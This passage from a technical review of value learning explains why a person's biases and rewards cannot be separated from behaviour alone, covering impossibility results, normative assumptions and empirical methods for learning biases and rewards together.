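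Loss aversion has a similar effect on choices if the judge applies it to whole clips. Suppose λ = 2 and the clips are worth 3 and 2 before a shared last step. If that step is worth 5, the totals are 8 and 7, and she prefers the better clip 73% of the time. If it is worth −5, she counts the totals of −2 and −3 as −4 and −6, and prefers the better clip 88% of the time.

But a trace doesn't show whether the judge made a mistake. She may give peak-end verdicts because she wants the highest total and judges it badly. Or she may care about the best moment and the ending, as someone choosing footage for a highlights reel might, and judge those well. Both explanations give the same probability for every choice. If the first is right, the robot should maximise the sum of its rewards, but if the second is right, it should aim for one very good moment and a good ending.

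The cycles that Xing looked for in Chatbot Arena votes are also traces. Xing gives an example with three answers, X, Y and Z, that are truly worth 2, 1 and 0, where judges attend more closely to some pairs than others. For some levels of attention, X beats Y with log-odds of 0.1, Y beats Z with 0.5, and X beats Z with only 0.1, so judges choose the better answer 52%, 62% and 52% of the time. If each answer had a single score, the log-odds of X beating Z would have to be 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. A learner that fits single scores anyway, from equal numbers of comparisons, gives Y about 0.33 and X about 0.27, so it ranks Y first even though most judges preferred X to each of the others.

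A bias that adds a fixed bonus to an option's score doesn't create cycles in judges' choices (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). If judges like a familiar format, each answer in that format gets the same bonus in every comparison, and the bonus becomes part of its score. So the absence of cycles doesn't show that the judges are unbiased.

### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Paul Christiano, who was first author on the original clip experiments, describes an "easy goal inference problem" that removes every practical obstacle to working out what someone wants. The learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find some reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano writes that even this version "remains wide open".

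The table lets the learner imitate the person perfectly. To do better than she does, the learner must identify her mistakes, which the table doesn't mark. Christiano therefore calls the model of her errors "the main affair". Simple error models have been good enough in narrow tasks such as driving between two places, where people act more or less rationally, but he doubts they will work for designing a city or running a company.

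Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the table alone can't solve the problem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1, and a planner p, which contains all her skill and all her biases. Her *policy* π is the complete rule for what she does in every state. The planner turns the reward function into the policy:

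p(R) = π

The learner knows π exactly and knows how the world responds to each action. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with her behaviour if it satisfies the equation.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner that turns R into π. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so R could be anything. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may love coffee, hate it or not care, because for each of these attitudes there is a planner that produces the same habit.

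Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. To work out how likely her behaviour is under a given reward function, a learner has to average over the planners she might have, so it needs a probability for each planner, which it can't get from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

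### No safe course of action

A robot that doesn't know what a person wants might look for a cautious course of action that does fairly well whatever the person wants. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues rule this out in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies robots whose reward signal may be wrong in unknown ways. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to unknown planners.

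Let M be the highest total the robot could collect under a reward function R, let m be the lowest, and let V be what it does collect. If R is what the person wants, the robot's regret is M − V. If she wants the exact opposite, −R, the best possible total is −m and the robot collects −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap between M and m gives:

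worst-case regret of any course of action ≥ ½ × largest possible regret

Suppose the possible totals run from −10 to 10. A robot that collects 0 has a regret of 10 whether the person wants what it guessed or the opposite. A robot that collects 4 has a regret of 6 if its guess is right and 14 if she wants the opposite. The bound concerns the worst case, and matters only to someone who takes the opposite reward function seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that dismissing that function, as most people would, requires a reason.

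### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

We usually dismiss strange explanations because they are complicated. Countless rules fit the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, and some of them make the next number 57. *No-free-lunch theorems* generalise this by proving that no learning method beats any other on average over all possible data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the standard response, which is to assume that the world has some structure and prefer the simplest theory that fits (Occam's razor).

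Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this also works for planners and rewards. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. They then construct three compatible pairs that no sensible person would accept:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
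| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always chooses wrongly |

They prove that all three pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. The shortest program that encodes a compatible pair can produce π by running its planner on its reward function. A few more lines of code can then produce any row of the table from π, for example by adding a planner that always outputs π and a reward function that is always 0. Each row therefore needs at most a few more lines than the simplest pair, whatever that pair is.

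A fourth pair is more worrying because it isn't obviously silly. Suppose the pair (p, R) describes a person correctly, biases included. Define the planner −p as the one that reverses the sign of any reward function and then applies p. Then:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The pair (−p, −R) describes someone who wants the opposite of what the real person wants, but pursues it so badly that she behaves exactly as the real person does. This pair adds only two minus signs to (p, R), so the two are about equally complex. An AI that maximised −R would do the most harm possible by the real person's standards.

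The remaining step is to show that the sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but label it a conjecture. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and finding one would probably solve the whole problem.

Their first argument is that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about biases. For example, people offer more for goods after seeing a high number, even if the number is part of their own social security number. The pair would have to specify how strong this effect is in every situation, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that much of this detail can't come from the behaviour itself, because judgements of whether the same behaviour is rational differ between cultures and between individuals. In one experiment they cite, some participants changed their minds about the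 rational answer to a puzzle after hearing an argument for the other side. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to read people's goals from their actions without finding one.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. One could penalise slow programs as well as long ones, but the planner that works from habit takes no longer to run than the behaviour itself. Limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward function separately fails too, because each pair in the table has one part that is almost empty. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a description in which the person acts from habit in half of all situations and is perfectly rational in the rest.

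### From actors to judges

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is about people who act, but with little change it also applies to people who judge. An evaluation rule replaces the planner, and a table of how often the judge prefers each clip to each other clip replaces the policy. For any reward function, some evaluation rule ignores it and reproduces the table. The regret bound still holds, because its proof doesn't depend on why the robot lacks information about the reward function.

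The sign-flipped pair takes a familiar form for judges. In the Boltzmann model, reversing the sign of β and of every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged:

β(sum A − sum B) = (−β)[(−sum A) − (−sum B)]

A judge with β = −1 and reversed rewards gives segments A and B reward sums of −8 and −7. She usually picks the segment she likes less, so she chooses A 73% of the time, just as the ordinary judge does. Researchers exclude her by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer. This assumption is natural, but no verdict could confirm it.

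A judge's verdicts can sometimes rule out the explanation that she makes no systematic errors. If the learner has to give each step a single number, the peak-end verdicts won't fit. Scoring each clip as a whole can make the judge appear unbiased again, but not if her preferences form a cycle. By contrast, an actor's behaviour always fits the claim that she is perfectly rational, because the learner can reward each action for being the one she takes.

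Xing proves an impossibility result directly for comparisons. In this model, the log-odds that a judge chooses option i over option j are:

log-odds = η + β(v_i − v_j)

Here v_i and v_j are the options' true values. The attention multiplier β and the default tendency η can differ from pair to pair. For any choice of values and multipliers, setting η to whatever is left over fits the data exactly. Even without default tendencies, any values that put each pair in the observed order will fit, with a suitable β for each pair.

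Suppose judges choose the safer of two plans 52% of the time. This could be because the plans differ in value by only 0.08 and judges see the difference clearly (β = 1), or because they differ by 8 but the danger is hard to notice (β = 0.01). A learner that uses the standard model will treat the plans as nearly equal in both cases.

These results don't contradict the theorem that regret judgements identify the best behaviour, because that theorem assumes the learner already knows how judges evaluate clips.

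### Ambiguity that more evidence can reduce

Rewards are ambiguous even when the learner knows the planner, but this ordinary ambiguity is milder. The arbitrary scale of the rewards, for example, doesn't affect which behaviour is best. A more interesting kind is *potential shaping*. Let Φ give each state an arbitrary number, and let γ be the discount factor. The new reward function is:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s)

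Adding a bonus for entering a state and a penalty for leaving it that cancels the bonus does not change the best behaviour in that environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that an expert's behaviour can identify the reward function only up to changes of this kind.

Suppose a person at a fork takes the left path 73% of the time. If she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the left path is worth 1 more in total than the right, but the extra reward could come from the path itself or from its destination. Researchers can tell which by making the path lead somewhere else. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that watching a rational person in enough environments resolves this kind of ambiguity. Adding environments doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores the reward function can produce any behaviour in the new environments too.

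Economists have studied a related problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that behaviour cannot reveal a person's discount factor, rewards and beliefs about the world all at once without further restrictions. Knowing one of the three helps to infer the others. For example, if we know that a player who is serving gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, her choices can show what she believes about her chances.

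In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of a person who discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. Only discounting by a constant factor per step rules out such reversals.

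Skalse and Abate add a resolute type, who keeps to the original plan, to the naive and sophisticated types described earlier. In this example, the resolute type exercises, the naive type buys the membership but then goes home, and the sophisticated type never buys it. Suppose a learner knows a person's type, discount function and β, and has unlimited data on her behaviour in one task. Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any task with a limited number of steps, the learner still can't work out what would be best for her at a constant discount factor. The proof excludes the case where that factor equals her own discount for a one-step delay.

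Suppose a person halves any reward that is one step away. She can go home and get 0, or enter a building and get one reward immediately and another a step later. Under one reward function, entering gives −4 and then 10, like exercise. Under another, it gives 4 and then −6, like a night of heavy drinking. She values the first at −4 + 5 = 1 and the second at 4 − 3 = 1, so with β = 1 she enters 73% of the time in either case. Without discounting, the first is worth 6 and the second −2. A learner meant to help her overcome her impatience can't tell from her choices whether to encourage her or stop her.

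More varied evidence would help here, because the learner could offer her the second step by itself. Asking her to judge a clip of that step alone would also help, as in the earlier example of the shed, if she judges the clip by the rewards within it.

A person can also misperceive what happens to her. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among options with different success rates and learns from the results. A biased user sees a real success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. If an option succeeds at rate μ, she therefore sees successes at the rate:

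ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

With u = 1 and v = 0.5, options that succeed 20% and 60% of the time appear to the biased user to succeed 60% and 80% of the time. She acts exactly like an unbiased user whose options really succeed at those higher rates, as long as both start with the same beliefs and learn the same way. In simulations, programs given up to 800 choices correctly identified the biased user half the time, no better than guessing.

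An observer who knew the true success rates could often tell the two users apart. Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can expose some biases by manipulating outcomes. They simulated a user with confirmation bias, who reinterprets more failures as successes the more confident she is in an option. When they made the option fail every time, an unbiased user gave up on it, while the biased one kept choosing it. After 16 forced failures, an observer could guess from the user's next choice whether she was biased and be right about 95% of the time. However, they consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, and the method can't detect a bias that makes the user miss a fixed share of successes.

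The test also assumes that people want successes, as both simulated users do. A real person might keep choosing a failing option because she likes it for its own sake, as a loyal supporter of a losing football team does, and the test would classify her as biased.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Armstrong and Mindermann's results about simplicity depend on the programming language, because a program can be short in one language and long in another. One could invent a language in which "0" stands for the sensible pair, which would make that pair the simplest. They reply that their results hold for any language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, are short. The invented language gives the right answer only because its designer already knew that answer. But they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

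A more serious objection is that the same reasoning would defeat Occam's razor everywhere. Physicists explain events by laws that act on initial conditions. One could instead propose a theory with no initial conditions, whose only law is a list of everything that happens. By Armstrong and Mindermann's construction, this theory is hardly more complex than the simplest one, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

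In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong argues that having two theories that predict the same observations is harmless in physics, but matters when the theories are about a person's preferences. Suppose someone proposes that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could tell this theory apart from general relativity, but either gives the right predictions. Two theories of a person's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, but an AI that tries to satisfy those preferences will act very differently depending on which it adopts. A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and doesn't take heroin. Perhaps she doesn't really want coffee and drinks it by mistake. Or perhaps her mistake is avoiding heroin, since she would want more of it once she had tried it.

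This answer is mostly convincing. Physicists need to separate laws from initial conditions when they ask what would have happened if things had started differently, and the theory with no initial conditions would mislead them. But they can often set up the new conditions and observe what happens. The learner has to infer what a person would do without her biases, and no experiment can remove all of them.

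The conjecture is more vulnerable. The sensible pair is complex, but it may not be more complex than the alternatives, which must also produce complex human behaviour. Perhaps people pursue goals by fallible planning, and the shortest program that generates their behaviour works the same way. The three strange pairs would then have to contain that program plus a little extra. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a theory's probability, so a pair that was ten bits longer would be about a thousand times less likely.

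Nobody has shown whether the sensible pair is the shortest. If it isn't, more data won't correct the error, because all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour and so keep the relative probabilities the prior gave them. Even if the sensible pair is the shortest, its sign-flipped version is only a few bits longer, which is a small margin for avoiding the worst possible outcome.

### Is there a reward to find?

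In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that "this person wants R" is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. A commenter called Veedrac objects that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who thinks otherwise is factually wrong. He compares preferences to temperature. We can choose whether a thermometer's numbers rise or fall with heat, but some things really are hotter than others.

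Armstrong replies that people understand one another because evolution gave them a shared capacity for empathy, which makes some interpretations feel obvious. An AI without that capacity could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational. Veedrac may well be right that there is a fact about what he wants, but if so, the evidence for it comes partly from his feelings and his brain. The theorem concerns what an observer can learn from behaviour, and it would hold even if every preference were objectively real.

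Examining a person's reasoning might therefore help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a bet by Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both calculations lead her to call, but if we could read her reasoning as a computer program, we could see whether it called when the chance of winning was above or below one half.

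This works only if we know what the parts of the program mean. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might represent something else, and a human brain has no labels. In practice, we would watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but this relies on our existing assumptions about people, such as that her feelings for Bob don't depend on whether she has seen his hand.

People may also have no single reward function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that some human values may be impossible to compare on one scale, and that a rational person doesn't have to maximise any single quantity. It proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles instead of anyone's preferences. Christiano has a similar worry about the easy goal inference problem. He suspects that cognitive science is more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined" than to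 answer it.

If this is right, choices fail to reveal the true reward function because there isn't one, which makes the theorem less alarming. But a designer who stops looking for a single reward function still has to decide which of a judge's verdicts to follow and which to treat as mistakes, and can't do so from the verdicts alone.

### Normative assumptions

People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. The researchers call these *normative assumptions*, and they concern which goals are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example is the rule that β is positive. Others would be that a person's choices are more reliable when she is calm, and that nobody wants a broken flowerpot for its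 own sake.

A single assumption can be enough to separate a bias from a value. For the two judges who never disagree, suppose we know from the price of flowerpots that a broken one is worth −2. Their verdicts then imply that λ = 2. If we instead assume that λ = 1, the same verdicts imply that the penalty is 4. But the learner will fit the data perfectly even if the assumption is wrong, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the assumption is right.

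It is unclear how many assumptions a learner would need for human behaviour as a whole, but in *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, Armstrong guesses that a few would be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists expect. He also argues that no simple definition can distinguish a bias from a preference without referring to human judgement. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because researchers could extract the assumptions that people already make about one another instead of inventing new ones.

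A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objects that this only moves the problem, because people's methods of working out what others want are as hard to identify from behaviour as the wants themselves. Suppose an annotator says that another judge was "fooled by the strong finish" of segment B. To learn from this, an algorithm has to assume that she means what she says and is right about it, and neither her words nor the other judge's choices can establish that. The objection is logically correct, but some assumptions may still be safer than others. Assuming that people are usually sincere when they point out a mistake seems much less risky than assuming that people never make mistakes.

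## Learning the bias and the reward together

To learn a person's biases and her reward function together, a program needs an assumption that her choices can't supply. Researchers have tried assuming that her bias is one of a short list, that she is nearly rational, that she has the same bias in every task, or that her biases or rewards can be partly measured in some other way. Any of these assumptions can make the problem solvable, but a false one leads to new mistakes.

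### A short list of known biases

The oldest approach is to write down a few candidate biases and work out which combination of bias and reward best explains a person's behaviour. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this for people who discount hyperbolically or have false beliefs about their surroundings. They used Bayesian inference, which gives each combination a starting probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well that combination predicted the behaviour.

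Suppose a woman on her way to a salad bar passes a bakery and stops for cake. Perhaps she prefers cake, perhaps she prefers salad but gives in to nearby temptations, or perhaps she prefers salad and has no bias. If the three explanations start out equally likely, and the stop has a probability of 90% under each of the first two and 10% under the third, then each of the first two now has a probability of 47%. The next day both shops are equally far away, and she chooses salad. That choice has a probability of 10% if she prefers cake and 90% under each of the other two explanations. After both days, the temptation explanation has a probability of 82%.

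The 82% depends on which explanations were on the list. If we add the explanation that she prefers salad but believed the salad bar was closed on the first day, and it predicts each choice with probability 90%, then temptation and false belief get 45% each. A program that left out this explanation would confidently help her avoid bakeries, even if she instead needed to know the salad bar's opening hours.

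A program that assumes the wrong bias can also learn the wrong reward. Shah and colleagues give an example in their 2019 paper on learning biases from data. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. A program that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

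A list that comes close to the real bias may still be good enough, under the conditions that Hong and colleagues identified.

### Inferring how far ahead people look

In November 2026, Kim, Jeong and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, considered only one bias, limited foresight, but let its strength vary from moment to moment. Their data came from two simulated games, one in which 52 people crossed a road on foot and another in which 47 people overtook cars on a highway.

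The program has several planners that share one reward function. A planner with depth h adds up the rewards of the next h steps and relies on a rough learned estimate for everything after that. The depths ran from 2 to 10 steps in the crossing game and from 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) in the highway game. To find the reward function, the program trains a network to tell people's moves from the planners' moves. The reward is part of that network, and the planners practise on it until their moves look more like people's. Kim and colleagues then freeze the planners and fit p(h | s), the probability that a person in state s is looking h steps ahead:

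P(action a in state s) = Σ p(h | s) × P(planner h takes a in s)

The table shows how often each model's likeliest move matched the person's move in episodes it had not seen.

| Model | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no limit on foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mixture of depths fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
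| Plain imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary clearly improved the predictions, though a program that simply copied people did better still. It is less clear whether the reward improved. In the crossing game, the new reward function had a correlation of 0.75 with the standard method's, compared with about 0.85 between two runs of the standard method. In the highway game, the figures were 0.86 and about 0.83, so modelling foresight changed the reward no more than rerunning the standard method did.

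One reason may be that the program learns the reward first, treating all depths as equally likely in every state, and works out the depths only afterwards. Kim and colleagues chose this order because learning both at once imitated people less well, but it means the program can't use its estimate of someone's foresight to correct the reward. Both games also had a known score that could be used to check the learned reward directly, but the main tests measured imitation.

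If people's lapses have another cause, such as misjudging a car's speed, the program may still describe them as a change in foresight. Kim and colleagues looked for outside evidence that the inferred depth reflects foresight, but what they found is fairly weak support. More anxious people varied their depth less in the crossing game (a correlation of −0.30, p = 0.033), but the link was no longer significant after they controlled for the task score. In the highway game, the measure of how depth changes near another car differed a lot between training runs.

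### One planner for many tasks

Shah and colleagues wanted to avoid lists altogether and have a neural network learn the planner, whatever its biases. The impossibility theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way in all sufficiently similar tasks. They then tried two further assumptions separately: that the researchers know the person's reward function in some of the tasks, and that the person is close to optimal.

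Their network f has adjustable settings θ. It takes in a map w and a reward function r, and it outputs a probability for every action in every state. The aim is to make these probabilities match the person's behaviour π:

loss = cross-entropy between f_θ(w, r) and π

The calculation is differentiable, so one can work out how a small change in either θ or r would change the loss. The same network can therefore learn a planner when the rewards are known, or rewards when the planner is known.

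When the rewards are known for some tasks, the method has two steps. The program first holds those rewards fixed and adjusts θ until the network plans as the person does, including her mistakes. It then freezes θ and adjusts the rewards in the other tasks until the network's output matches her behaviour in them.

When the rewards are unknown, the program first generates random maps and rewards, computes the best behaviour for them and trains the network to reproduce it. It then freezes the network, which is now a near-optimal planner, and makes a first guess at the person's rewards. Finally, it adjusts the network and the rewards together. Without the near-optimal start, the network could learn to minimise the reversed reward −r, which would fit the behaviour equally well.

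The tests used simulated people on grids of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares in each grid had a reward or a penalty, and a move sometimes failed and sent the person sideways. There were six kinds of people: optimal, naive, sophisticated, myopic, overconfident (who underestimated the chance of slipping) and underconfident. Each kind also had a noisy variant that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, making 12 in all. The program received 8,000 tasks for each of the 12. In the version of the method with known rewards, 7,000 of those tasks came with their rewards.

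### What the learned planners recovered

Shah and colleagues scored each learned reward function by having a perfect planner follow it and measuring the true reward earned as a share of the maximum possible. The table averages their results over the six people without noise, the six with noise, and all 12. The last column shows how often each program correctly predicted people's actions after the walls had moved.

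| Program | No noise | Noise | All | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 60% |
| Joint training, near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% | 61% |
| Assumes the Boltzmann model | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% | 59% |
| Assumes optimal behaviour | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% | 59% |
| Joint training, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 69% |

The program in the last row predicted actions best for all 12 people but learned almost nothing about what they wanted, so choosing a program by predictive accuracy would have selected the worst one at learning rewards. Its score was the same 2.6% for each person, which suggests that its reward function hardly depended on whose behaviour it was given. The network had probably learned to produce the behaviour while making little use of the reward, much like the planner in the impossibility proof that ignores its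 input.

The two programs that learned a planner successfully did better on average than those that assumed one. But most of this advantage came from learning how random people were rather than how they were biased. For people without noise, assuming optimal behaviour did as well as learning the planner. For people with noise, the Boltzmann assumption came within a percentage point of joint training. Choosing the better of these two standard assumptions based only on whether someone was noisy would have averaged 85.7%, almost as much as joint training.

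Learning a bias helped most clearly with the noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated people. When some rewards were known, the program earned 98.5% and 98.8% for these two, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for a program that assumed the Boltzmann model. Joint training did no better than the Boltzmann assumption in these cases, so the known rewards seem to have been necessary.

Assuming optimal behaviour worked surprisingly well for people whose behaviour had no noise, because the test required little knowledge of the reward. Shah and colleagues point out that if a biased person eventually reaches the best square, a program only has to identify that square, go there and stay. The wrong assumption would probably do more harm in a task that depended on the relative sizes of several rewards.

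### The price of an approximate planner

A network that can learn any planner only approximates each one. To measure how much reward this loses, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumed near-optimal behaviour. For the optimal person without noise, the exact planner obtained 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the network with some known rewards and 88.5% for joint training. The approximation therefore reduced the reward by about ten percentage points even when there was no bias to learn.

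The exact planner also beat both learned planners on all five biased people without noise, although its assumption about them was wrong. For the naive person, for example, it earned 96.1%, while the better learned planner earned 91.1%. But it did badly when people were noisy, earning only 8.7% for the noisy version of the optimal person. Its average over all 12 people was 71.9%. An exact planner is a good choice only if its assumption about noise is roughly right.

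In 2019, Shah and colleagues concluded that the flexibility of a learned planner did not yet outweigh its disadvantages, and that programs would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. They expected better networks to narrow the gap. But a better network wouldn't help if the assumptions were false. They call the assumption that people plan in the same way in every task very strong, because people may use rules of thumb specific to one kind of task.

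### Calibrating a judge on known rewards

The version with known rewards is probably the easiest to adapt to judges. If researchers teach the loss-averse judge from earlier that a broken flowerpot is worth −2, her verdicts show that her λ is 2. They don't know the penalty for spilled coffee, but if her verdicts on it imply that λ times the penalty is 10, they can infer that the penalty is 5.

This calculation can fail in two ways. She may be loss-averse about flowerpots but not about coffee, in which case the true penalty is 10. Or she may never have accepted the value she was taught. If she is an unbiased judge who thinks a broken flowerpot is worth −4, dividing her other penalties by two understates how much she cares about those outcomes. Testing her memory of the points would not detect the second problem, because she may remember the −2 and still disagree with it.

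### Inferring attention when the reward is known

Some researchers have measured the bias and left learning the reward for later. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assume the reward is known and infer what a driver fails to notice.

In their model, a driver plans with a simplified picture of the scene that contains only some of the objects. She tends to include an object if planning without it would cost her reward, but each object takes effort to keep in mind, and she may have a habit of noticing or ignoring objects of its kind. For a picture C:

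P(C) ∝ exp(true value of planning with C − number of objects in C + Σ λ_k × objects of kind k in C)

Here λ_k is the strength of the habit for kind k and is unrelated to loss aversion. Suppose noticing a patch of ice raises a driver's expected reward by 15, and her habit of ignoring ice has strength −10. The log-odds that she notices the ice are 15 − 1 − 10 = 4, so she notices it 98% of the time. If noticing it raises her expected reward by only 3, the log-odds are −8 and she almost never notices it.

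Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random habits and tried to recover those habits from their driving. The estimates were good for ice and traffic cones but poor for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100, so nearly every driver notices a car in her way, whatever her habits. If noticing it gains her 80, even a habit of −50 leaves the log-odds of noticing at 29. A bias may therefore be hardest to measure where mistakes carry the largest penalties, because people override it there.

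They also tested whether a standard program could explain an inattentive driver's routes by assuming she liked driving on ice. The program could fit a bonus for driving on ice, a discount factor and two kinds of random error, but it still couldn't reproduce her routes. A program free to reward every action separately could still have matched her behaviour, so her routes help distinguish inattention from a preference for ice only if one has already restricted the reward function.

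A second set of tests used ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads. The method recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers from 12 minutes of driving each, but no human driver took part. If the assumed reward is wrong, the method will classify a value as a bias. For example, it would classify someone who enjoys sliding on ice as inattentive. Banerjee and colleagues name learning the reward and the bias together as future work.

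### Directing people's attention

Researchers can also change what a person pays attention to and see whether her behaviour changes. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May 2026) studies people who guide a robot arm by hand as it carries a cup of coffee across a table. Someone who concentrates on keeping the cup upright may move it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't thinking about it.

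Their model gives each feature of the task, such as distance from the laptop, its own rationality parameter:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i)

Here φ_i is the amount of feature i along the path, θ_i is how much she values it and β_i is how carefully she attends to it. Only the product of β_i and θ_i affects her behaviour. A product of 0.5 could mean that the laptop matters a lot to her but she neglected it (θ = 5, β = 0.1), or that it matters little to her and she gave it her full attention (θ = 0.5, β = 1).

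To tell the two cases apart, Merker and colleagues have the robot look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, say that it is uncertain about them and request new demonstrations. If this request raises β to 1 and does not change θ, the product βθ becomes 5 in the first case and stays at 0.5 in the second. The learner then fits one set of values to both batches of demonstrations, with a low β for the neglected feature in the first batch and a high β in the second.

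Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the full range of the test paths. Asking for more demonstrations without naming it made the reward worse by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behaviour first made it worse by 0.016. But when the learner ignored the difference in attention between the batches, naming the feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the learner applied the attention weights to all three groups, the groups no longer differed significantly. Most of the gain seems to have come from the assumption about attention rather than from better demonstrations.

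Merker and colleagues also chose the high and low values of β by testing them on simulated people, so the learner did not infer that assumption from people's behaviour. If the question does more than restore attention, the learned reward will be wrong. For example, a person who hears that the robot is unsure about the laptop may steer much further away from it than she thinks necessary, and the learner will overestimate how much she cares about it.

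One could try the same thing with a judge by asking her to watch the flowerpot and then showing her the same clips again. If her verdicts changed, that would suggest she had overlooked it the first time, though she might also be giving it too much weight because somebody mentioned it.

### Measuring the conditions of judgement

The conditions in which people judge provide another outside measurement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose to audit annotation work for shifts caused by strain. Suppose a fraction f of judgements come from annotators under strain, and strain raises the probability of preferring one kind of answer by δ. The overall probability is then:

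observed probability = unstrained probability + f × δ

If f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a pair that should split evenly splits 53 to 47, and the learner infers a reward gap of log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. Training can enlarge the effect. Developers usually train language models on the learned reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, the bias multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/penalty strength), which is about 3.3 when the strength is 0.1.

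An audit for this shift would use records that companies already hold. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing verdicts with session length, the gaps between judgements and the share of distressing material an annotator has recently seen. They predict, for instance, that a preference for unconditionally comforting answers will grow with exposure to such material. Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If annotators work in groups of 200 and verdicts within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 annotators provide only as much information as 48 independent ones.

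These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has yet measured f or δ. An audit could estimate how verdicts differ between rested and strained annotators, but treating the difference as bias assumes that the rested verdicts are right. That assumption will often be reasonable, but an annotator who has read many messages from people in distress may also have learned something about what helps them. The method also cannot detect biases that rested annotators share.

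### Restrictions from economics

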